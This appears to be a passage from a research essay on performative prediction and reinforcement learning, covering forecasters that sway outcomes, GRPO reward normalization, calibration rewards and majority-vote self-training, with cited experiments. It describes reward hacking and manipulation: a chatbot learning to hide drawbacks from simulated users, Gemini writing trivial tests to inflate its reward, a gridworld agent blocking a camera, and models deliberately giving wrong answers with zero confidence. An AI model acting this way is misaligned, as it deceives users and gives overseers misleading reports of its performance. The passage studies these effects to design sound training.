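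No other mixture fixes this. Let f be the probability that the unsafe action fails, and H the number of stages. In either environment, one of the two rivals that always repeat a single action is certain to survive and the other survives with probability (1 − f)^H, so their average survival probability is ½[1 + (1 − f)^H]. A deployed policy faces whichever environment is worse for it, where it survives with probability at most (1 − f/2)^H. This is lower than the rivals' average when there are two or more stages, so whatever the mixture, at least one rival does better. With ten stages and f = 0.2, the rivals average 55%, and no deployed policy survives more than 35% of the time.

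Randomizing works for predictors partly because their losses are convex, so a learner can deploy the average of two good rivals and lose no more than the rivals do on average. But in the survival chain, averaging the two rivals stage by stage gives a policy that chooses each action with equal probability. In the two-stage example, this policy survives 25% of the time, while the rivals average 50%. Drawing one rival at random for each episode is even worse, because the environment responds to the one drawn. A policy that always chooses action 1 gets environment B, where it fails.

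Occupancy measures would solve the problem if the rewards changed but the transitions stayed fixed. For any two policies, there would then be a policy whose state-action visit frequencies are exactly the average of theirs, so its reward would also be the average of theirs. When the transitions also change, visit frequencies that are possible in one environment may be impossible in another.

The failure of global stability isn't necessarily a reason to change policy, though. As in mixed stability for predictors, the rivals aren't evaluated in the environments they would produce. If the learner deployed the policy that always chooses action 1, it would do worse than with even odds. Even odds is the performatively optimal policy for the survival chain, since no policy can survive more often in its own environment.

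### How much the transitions can change

Mandal recovers an approximate form of global stability by assuming that all the transition functions stay within a distance ε_P of some reference. The transition functions can still change discontinuously within that range, and the rewards can change in any way. A version of the earlier method that doesn't weight states by visits then reduces the global gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

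This limit is zero if only the rewards change, but it grows quickly when transitions change and γ is high. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

A better method might leave a much smaller gap. For learners that see only the results of their own policies, Mandal proves that a gap of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 here, is sometimes unavoidable. The proof uses one hidden action that succeeds more often than the others if the learner chooses it less than half the time, and less often otherwise. However, the proof covers only learners with a limited number of sample runs, about 8,300 here if there are 20 actions. The survival chain gives a much smaller lower bound, proportional to ε_P², that holds however much data the learner has.

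With several learners, global stability can fail even in a fixed environment. In a two-player survival chain, the second player chooses which action is safe and gains when the first player fails, so the second player acts as the environment map. Local stability is still achievable for every player. Stronger results need more structure, such as a potential game, where one shared function measures what each player gains by changing policy. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) proves that such games have a performatively stable equilibrium if the environment's sensitivity is limited, and that players who each follow their own policy gradient get close to one.

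## What do the theories predict when the outcome resolves within one training episode?

Suppose a forecaster in training reports a probability for the charity appeal, donors respond, the appeal closes, and the training algorithm then scores the report, all within one episode. Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning both cover this case, but the stable report is 0.75 in the first and 0.833 in the second.

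Performative prediction scores an alternative report on the outcomes that followed the deployed one. If 75% of appeals succeeded after a report of 0.75, an alternative report of 0.833 is scored on the same 75% success rate. Performative reinforcement learning instead evaluates an alternative policy in the environment M(π) that the deployed policy π produced. This fixes the rule by which donors respond to reports but lets their response change with the report, so a policy that reports 0.833 is scored on the 76.7% success rate that follows such a report.

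### The outcome as a transition

The charity appeal is a very short Markov decision process. It starts with an appeal that has no forecast yet, the action is the report p, and the next state is success with probability

P(success | p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

and failure otherwise. The reward is minus the squared loss. This transition function already contains the donors' response to every possible report, so it stays the same whatever policy the forecaster follows. M(π) is therefore one fixed process M, and for any rival policy π′,

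V(π′, M(π)) = V(π′, M(π′)) = V(π′, M)

The test for a stable policy uses V(π′, M(π)) and the test for an optimal policy uses V(π′, M(π′)). Since the two values are equal, the stable and optimal policies are the same. Here they always report 0.833.

Training that maximizes reward therefore aims at the performative optimum, and a policy that is stable in the reinforcement-learning sense fully exploits its influence. Under Mandal's definition of stability, a rival policy "does not receive its own performative effect", but this excludes only effects that carry over from one deployment to the next. When all of the influence falls within an episode, Chen and Huang's description of earlier work as pursuing suboptimal stable policies doesn't fit.

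This translation and the calculations for the charity appeal below are deductions from the definitions. Treutlein and Hudson had already noted the simplest case, in which a policy gradient on the score of a single report leads to the optimum.

Influence can also take both routes. Suppose donors respond partly to the report for their own appeal and partly to the forecaster's reputation, meaning the average report in its last deployment. If the report itself has influence c and reputation has influence 0.2 − c, the stable policy reports (1.2 − c)/(1.6 − 2c).

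| Influence within the episode | Influence between deployments | Stable prediction | Stable policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

### How much of the response arrives before scoring

The same response can be a transition or a change of environment, depending on where the episode ends. Suppose an appeal's chance of success starts at 0.75 and moves halfway towards 0.6 + 0.2p each round, as under geometric decay. The forecaster makes one report, can't revise it, and receives a score after H rounds. By then a share w = 1 − 0.5^H of the response has arrived, and the chance of success is

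q = 0.75(1 − w) + (0.6 + 0.2p)w

The report's influence on the score is now 0.2w. Putting q into the average squared loss and finding the lowest point gives the best report:

p = (1.5 − 0.5w)/(2 − 0.8w)

| Rounds before scoring, H | Share of response, w | Best report | True probability | Loss saved compared with reporting 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.0008 |
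| 2 | 0.75 | 0.804 | 0.758 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.817 | 0.762 | 0.0029 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.0042 |

The honest report is 0.75 in every row because the appeal starts at the success rate that this report sustains. Any amount above 0.75 is exaggeration, which grows with the share of the response that arrives before scoring. Discounting doesn't change the best report because it multiplies every report's score by the same factor.

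The table assumes that every episode starts from 0.75. If each episode starts where the last one ended, reports settle slightly higher, at 0.786, 0.808 and 0.820 for one, two and three rounds. This happens because earlier exaggeration has raised the starting point, which is fixed within each new episode.

One extra round before scoring can move the best report from perfectly accurate to an extreme. The second charity's success rate moves towards 0.2 + 0.6p. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and again covers half the remaining distance each round. If scoring comes after one or two rounds, the best report is 0.5, which is perfectly accurate. After three rounds, the report's influence is 0.525, just above the point where the performative risk changes from convex to concave. The best reports are then 0 and 1, each with a loss of 0.2375, compared with 0.25 for the honest report.

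### Shared and separate outcomes

Developers often train language models by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method of this kind, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Whether this rewards answers for influencing the outcome depends on whether the sampled answers share an outcome.

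Suppose the forecaster samples eight reports for one appeal and the charity publishes their average. Each report then has only an eighth of the influence, 0.025. If the reward for each report is simply its own score, the reports settle where

2(p − q) + 0.025(1 − 2p) = 0

which gives 0.758. The charity could also publish one of the eight at random and score them all on the resulting outcome. The answer would be the same, because a report's expected score is linear in the event's probability.

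Subtracting the group's mean score removes even this small exaggeration. If donors raise the chance of success by a small amount Δ, the expected score of a report p rises by (2p − 1)Δ. Two equal reports gain equally, so the increase cancels when the algorithm compares their scores. The reports then settle at 0.75. For the squared score, this value is exact when the forecaster draws its reports from a bell curve of any width and trains only the centre (ignoring draws below 0 or above 1).

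By a standard result, subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update of a policy gradient if the baseline doesn't depend on the report being scored. That condition fails here because each report moves the shared outcome and so changes the scores of the other seven. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, subtracts a learned estimate of the score that doesn't depend on the sampled report, so it would leave the reports at 0.758.

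Subtracting the group's mean gives the same rewards as Hudson's zero-sum competition, multiplied by 7/8. Hudson argues that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by default and that developers need to implement a zero-sum score explicitly. Here, a routine step for reducing noise has the same effect as an explicit zero-sum score, but only because the reports share an outcome.

If each of the eight reports instead goes to a separate appeal with its own donors, or to its own copy of a simulation, it no longer affects the other reports' scores. Subtracting the mean score then cancels nothing, and the reports settle at 0.833.

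| Arrangement | Reward is the report's own score | Reward is the score minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success fixed at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One outcome shared by eight reports | 0.758 | 0.75 |
| A separate outcome for each report | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The subtraction removes both noise and influence because a success affects all the reports that share it, whether it was lucky or the reports helped to cause it. When each report has its own outcome, the subtraction removes neither.

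Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem, because it removes the unequal weights that make an honest report the best one. When the sampled reports are close together, then without the division a success pushes the report up in proportion to 1 − p, and a failure pushes it down in proportion to p. With the division, the two pushes are equally strong. The average push is then proportional to 2q − 1, so the report keeps rising whenever success is more likely than not.

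Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in experiments. On invented data with known probabilities, GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest or highest value available. Its calibration error (the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies) was 0.24, compared with at most 0.005 for PPO and for GRPO without the division. The same happened when they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The error was 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the other two methods.

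A forecast could not have affected any of those outcomes. So if a forecaster trained with standard GRPO reports that the charity appeal is certain to succeed, that is no evidence that training rewarded it for influencing donors. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It adds that the distortion can also flatten a forecast or, when there are more than two outcomes, shift probability between them.

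### Forecasters trained on real events

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster that had no influence on the outcomes. They gave the language model Qwen3-32B questions about events that had already happened, together with news from before each event. A separate frozen model looked up the outcomes in later news, without access to the forecasts. The training algorithm sampled four forecasts per event, scored them with the logarithmic score and subtracted the group's mean score from each.

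Since the outcomes couldn't respond to the forecasts, honest reports earned the most reward. After training on 5,120 questions, the forecaster's average squared loss on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Mistakes by the frozen model would add noise to the scores, but the forecaster couldn't exploit them by changing that model's input. Turtel and colleagues didn't test what happens when people respond to the forecasts after deployment.

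In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening the models searched the web and answered about 500 questions, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. The system looked up the outcomes a day later and updated the models. Over eight days of training, the forecasts generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

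The delay leaves time for a forecast to affect the outcome, but the models could only search and report a probability, so they had no obvious way to influence events. Publishing the forecasts could give them one. However, the four forecasts that the system samples for each question share one outcome, so comparing them with each other would remove most of the reward for changing that outcome. Giving each sample its own simulated world would restore the full reward.

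### Hidden incentives and outer loops

A training rule that ignores some effect can reward that effect when the rule becomes part of a larger system. Krueger and colleagues studied this in 2020 and introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour, and hidden otherwise.

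They used two simple unit tests, in which influence is rewarded only one round later, to find which algorithms reveal an incentive that should stay hidden.

In the supervised test, a model predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so the best predictions are zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one quantity makes the other zero in the next round, and therefore perfectly predictable. That false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared loss.

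The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner with a discount factor of zero should still defect, because it counts only the current reward.

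Plain gradient descent and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, almost always passed the tests, meaning they ignored the delayed benefit. But learners often failed with an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

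Learners failed even with T = 1, when the outer loop used only one round of rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection step responds to a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is receiving the benefit. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, the highest reward, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. In the next round, its previous action is a defection, so it earns −0.5 and becomes the worst performer.

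Two further experiments were run to separate the effect of this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. One replaced the selection step with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximized the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Over ten rounds, for example, always cooperating loses 5 points compared with always defecting, but gains 9 points from delayed benefits that arrive within those rounds. The outer loop in effect joins several one-step episodes into a longer one, and the delayed benefit becomes an ordinary transition inside it.

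The other experiment, which used Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer loop, isolated the correlation. The learner kept cooperating in three of the first five runs and in ten of 30 overall, even in experiments lasting 50,000 steps. But it did so only when it started with one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and its first round followed a cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence that failures of this kind are common.

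Outer loops are common in practice. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a developer may search for the best training settings by comparing total losses over whole episodes, which favours algorithms that optimize their influence. For example, a forecaster that learns from the gradient of the loss settles at 0.75. But if a developer trains many such forecasters, publishes their reports and keeps those with the lowest losses, this favours reports nearer 0.833.

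### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. If N is larger than the interval T, the outer loop selects among the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has changed.

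The method works much like subtracting a group's mean score, because competitors receive the gain and it no longer improves a learner's relative performance. It reduced failures in both unit tests nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every Q-learning run, the method kept cooperation from becoming the majority choice.

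But it didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users became more likely to return if the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks by ordinary supervised learning, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top.

Over 20 trials, adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could benefit from it.

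Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next. The method is also limited when outcomes resolve within an episode, because the charity's forecaster would receive its score, including the benefit of its influence, before moving to another copy.

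### Tests on language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, decides, and then rates the chatbot later in the same conversation. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful action far more often. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows a language model learning to change a user's decision because of a reward later in the episode.

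In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without credit for such later rewards. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, and another language model rewarded tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered the problem poorly. Gemini then wrote code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed. The tests are part of the state for the second step, so they affect the later reward through an ordinary state transition.

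Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards from both steps. This taught the model to write correct but very easy tests that all had the same answer. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on better, held-out tests. When training credited each step only with its own reward, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-out tests.

Both versions used the same feedback. Both tried easy tests during training, so the difference came from what the training rewarded, not from what the model happened to explore.

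Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon more finely in a simple gridworld. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, which would end the episode when a camera saw it. It could instead block the camera with another box and then collect the reward twice. An agent that optimized only one step ahead never learned to block the camera, but blocking became more likely as the horizon grew.

One-step optimization can't remove influence that acts within a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the charity's forecaster makes two reports, the success rate moves halfway after each, and only the later report is scored. The earlier report can affect the score only by influencing donors, so ordinary reinforcement learning leads to an earlier report of 1 and a later one of 0.797. If each step gets credit only for its own reward, training no longer pushes the earlier report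 to 1. But even after an honest earlier report of 0.75, the best later report is 0.781, because the later report still influences the outcome in the same step in which it is scored.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) placed 15 language models in simulated markets where forecasts move prices, without training them on the results. Each market had six forecasters and ran for 50 periods. If the average forecast of the next price is m, the current price becomes (m + 3)/1.05, and each forecaster earns more the closer this price is to its previous forecast. When the average forecast is 60, the current price is also 60. If all six forecasters repeated the latest price, any distance from 60 would shrink by about 5% per period.

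Some models settled at 60, while others extrapolated rising prices and created bubbles in which prices rose to more than five times that level. Advanced models that had predicted 60 among copies of themselves followed the trend when other forecasters did. In mixed markets, the same set-up sometimes produced stable prices and sometimes repeated bubbles.

A forecaster in this market can also move the price used to score its previous forecast, by about 0.16 for each unit it changes its next one. The experiment can't show whether training would teach a model to exploit this, but it shows that a shared outcome can be unstable even when no single forecaster has much influence and none has learned from its scores.

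### Why a model may not learn what training rewards

A model may never find the report that earns the most reward, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what it explored. Other starting points might make easy tests more or less likely to appear.

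The gain from influence may also be too small to detect, particularly when scoring comes early. If scoring comes after one round, the best report improves the score by only 0.0008, and distinguishing it from a report of 0.75 would take about 690,000 appeals with each report, compared with 29,000 if scoring comes after the full response. A forecaster trained on fewer appeals could easily end up above or below the best report by chance.

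The result can also depend on where training starts. When the second charity's score comes after three rounds, a forecaster that tries only nearby reports drifts towards 0 if it starts at 0.4 and towards 1 if it starts at 0.6.

A model can also exploit its influence even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Hudson's example is a model that has learned to search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that their method removes the reward for multi-step exploits but doesn't guarantee that the model won't use them.

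Training on past events can't rule this out. Suppose one forecaster has learned to report the event's probability and another has learned to report whatever will score best. When their forecasts can't affect the outcomes, both give the same reports and receive the same scores. Once the charity publishes their forecasts, the first reports 0.75 and the second reports 0.833.

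## What happens when the model's own output settles its score?

The charity's forecaster can change the outcome only by influencing donors. A language model that states its confidence in its own answer has much more control, because it also chooses the answer. It can make a report of zero confidence perfectly accurate by giving a wrong answer.

Let s be the chance that the answer is right. Once the model has committed to an answer, its stated confidence can't change s, so a proper score rewards honest confidence. The model affects s only through its choice of answer. With honest confidence, the average Brier penalty is s(1 − s), which is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. An answer that is certain to be right may be very hard to find, but the model can easily produce nonsense that is certain to be wrong. The model gives both the answer and the confidence within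 one episode, so training on reward favors whichever pair scores best.

### Adding a reward for correctness

A developer can add a reward of 1 for a right answer and give the Brier penalty a weight λ. With honest confidence, the average reward is then

s − λs(1 − s)

The reward changes with s at the rate 1 − λ + 2λs, which is lowest at s = 0. If λ is at most 1, the rate is never negative, so a better answer always earns more. If λ is above 1, slightly improving a very poor answer lowers the reward, and an answer earns more than nonsense only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/λ.

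| Chance of being right, s | Brier penalty alone | Correctness and Brier, λ = 1 | Correctness and Brier, λ = 2 | Correctness and log penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

When λ = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores −0.08 on average, while nonsense given with zero confidence scores 0. The model gains by trying only if its chance of being right is above 50%.

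The limit on λ comes from the case where a model reports zero confidence. The model then loses λ if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. The reward of 1 for correctness makes up for that loss only if λ is at most 1.

Under the logarithmic score, the loss is unbounded because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a log penalty of weight k, improving an answer lowers the reward whenever s is below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). That threshold is 0.27 for k = 1 and about 0.00005 for k = 0.1. A small weight therefore limits the problem to answers that are almost certainly wrong, but no positive weight removes it.

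### Language models trained on both

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved the general rule behind these cases. For any proper score, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer given with the same confidence. For the Brier score, this difference at confidence c is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1.

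They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with λ = 1 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with several paragraphs and the answer depends on two of them. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. They used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation that drove forecasts to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. A separate run used maths problems.

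| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, joint reward | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The joint reward barely reduced accuracy, as the theorem predicts. On the unfamiliar datasets, training on correctness alone raised the calibration error above the 0.40 measured before training. The joint reward roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large.

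Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier penalty alone, starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell from 63% to zero.

Another run used the same reward but applied updates only to the parts of the output after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. This restriction works like a stop-gradient, because training no longer rewards an answer for making its own correctness easier to predict.

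The log penalty gave mixed results. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log penalty, it gave invalid answers almost every time and had 0% accuracy, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version. The theory predicts this, since an answer with about a one-in-three chance of being right scores below zero on average under the log penalty. On HotpotQA, however, the log version still answered properly and was right 59.5% of the time.

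### A penalty that is too heavy

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested λ = 2 directly in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with three rewards. "HotpotQA with gaps" is HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Questions | Correctness only | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
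|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with gaps, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA with gaps, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |

The HotpotQA results fit the theory well. With λ = 2, giving up raises the model's expected score on questions it would probably get wrong. Accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions but by only a sixth on the easy ones.

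The two maths datasets fit less well. On BigMath, the model kept attempting hard questions that it got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, it gave up on every question, including some it could probably have answered. Overconfidence at the start of training may be one cause. With λ = 2, a model that always reports full confidence and is right 53% of the time earns −0.41 on average, so giving up immediately improves its score, even though honest confidence would score higher still on the questions it can answer. Qwen 3 4B, a newer and slightly larger model, didn't collapse on DeepMath with the same reward and reached 69% accuracy.

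Most of the wrong answers that both teams describe are open refusals, such as "Unknown" with confidence 0, or are empty or invalid. A plausible false answer would earn the same reward and be much harder to notice. Tan, Lin and colleagues warn that a developer could miss the problem if a model gave up on some questions while its overall accuracy was still rising.

They also generalize the λ condition to any pair of reward functions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A proper pair never rewards deliberate failure if, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. A log penalty can meet this condition in practice if the developer sets a minimum confidence. With a weight of 0.19 and a minimum of 1/202, the model showed no sign of giving up.

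Even λ = 1 gives the model little reason to attempt a very hard question. An answer with probability s of being right then earns s² on average, so one with a 5% chance earns only 0.0025 more than nonsense, compared with 0.05 more under a reward for correctness alone. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, Qwen 3 4B declined to answer 27% of the time before training. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 6%, while the joint reward left it at 25% with λ = 1 and raised it to 53% with λ = 2.

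*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) criticizes the λ = 1 reward for a related reason. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. The paper proposes a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

### Rewarding agreement with a majority vote

All of these rewards depend on someone knowing the right answers. Several research groups have tried to train models without known answers by rewarding consistent answers instead. The model answers the same question many times, and the training algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

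If a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer wins every vote and any other answer would score 0. The policy is therefore performatively stable. It is also optimal, because no policy can score more than 1. Both are true whether the answer is right or wrong, so a developer can't avoid the problem by aiming for a stable policy instead of an optimal one.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. In a vote among three samples, the right answer wins with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 64.8% if p is 0.6. A model refitted to the winning answers would then be right 64.8% of the time, rising to 71.6%, 80.3% and 89.9% over the next three rounds. If p starts at 0.4, the model is right 35.2% of the time after the first round, then 28.4%, 19.7% and 10.1%. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on a majority vote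 also shifts probability towards whichever answer is already ahead.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with a small share of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across different answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer would usually win. Self-training can therefore improve a model a great deal before its mistakes become a problem.

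### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that self-training brought both improvement and trouble. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched the best results of training on true answers.

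On the third set, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), accuracy peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving over the same period. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had started to respond to every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer. A similar collapse occurred on MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, when training went on for longer.

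A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem or by consistently giving each problem its own answer. The theory of stable and optimal policies doesn't predict which of these a model will learn. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on a test set of only 30 problems, it settled on a consistent answer to nearly every problem, but those answers weren't all the same, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agree, their rewards are equal and no longer push the model toward any answer.

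*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why the number of problems matters. All the problems share the model's parameters, so a small shift towards one answer can affect many problems at once and then grow. In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins above a critical number of problems, and doubling the strength of the connection between problems cuts that number to about a quarter. Ding also trained a small neural network in which removing this shared shift prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back.

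Shared parameters can also help. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), problems outside the training set that started with a wrong majority answer switched to a right one about three times as often as chance variation between samples would explain. A theory that treats each problem separately predicts that the wrong answer would become stronger. Training on many problems together can average out the errors in individual votes, so the updates resemble those from true answers. Training on true answers still gave better final results.

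The gains also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that under prolonged training, majority voting stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in maths. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at maths while its training reward went up.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to identify a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data.

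They also tried taking the majority votes from the original model and keeping them fixed. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as good as with constantly updated votes. This is what the theory of performative prediction would suggest. The fixed votes still contain mistakes, but they don't change as the model trains, so a mistake can't gain votes.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, likewise took their training signal from a frozen model, using its confidence in each answer instead of a vote. For one Qwen model, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 53.7% to 58.6%, but the calibration error only fell from 0.43 to 0.42.

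In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how often majority voting gives answers the wrong reward. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a problem agree on the same mistake and 20% are right. The vote rewards the 60% and denies a reward to the 20%, so 80% of the answers get the wrong reward. If the majority is right, none do, so the errors are largest when the model is confidently mistaken.

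To separate the causes, they added different kinds of errors to the true rewards for arithmetic problems. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the reward closely to the model's own predictions helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

They then compared several rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and testing it on six sets of maths problems.

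| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Votes pooled from two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Majority voting improved the typical answer but reduced the chance that at least one of eight answers was right. This fits the prediction that voting makes the model's most common answer more frequent and reduces less common answers, which are sometimes right.

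The pooled method trains two models on different problems and combines their answers to decide the rewards. It gives partial credit to less common answers when the models disagree, and merges the two models at the end. Pooling limits each model's influence over its own reward, much as a market of small traders limits each trader's influence on a forecast. But the two models can still agree on a wrong answer.

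### With and without an outside check

The joint reward for answers and confidence depends on an outside check of whether each answer is right. The main danger is that the calibration penalty outweighs this check, which keeping λ at or below 1 prevents. If a developer replaced the check with a majority vote, a model that always gave the same wrong answer with full confidence would earn 1, the highest possible reward, whatever the value of λ.

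Some newer methods partly restore the check. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes one that runs code to verify answers and gives verified answers more weight, so they can outvote more common answers.

Several predictions remain untested. The experiments above used λ = 1 and λ = 2 but nothing in between. With λ = 1.25, for example, giving up should have a higher expected score than trying only on questions that the model has less than a 20% chance of getting right. For majority voting, the prediction that an answer wins if it starts ahead applies to one question at a time, but in the experiments each model was trained on many questions with shared parameters.

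These experiments also can't show whether training would teach a model to influence people or events. A model could choose a wrong answer, or change which answer won the vote, but nothing it wrote could change the true answer to a maths problem.
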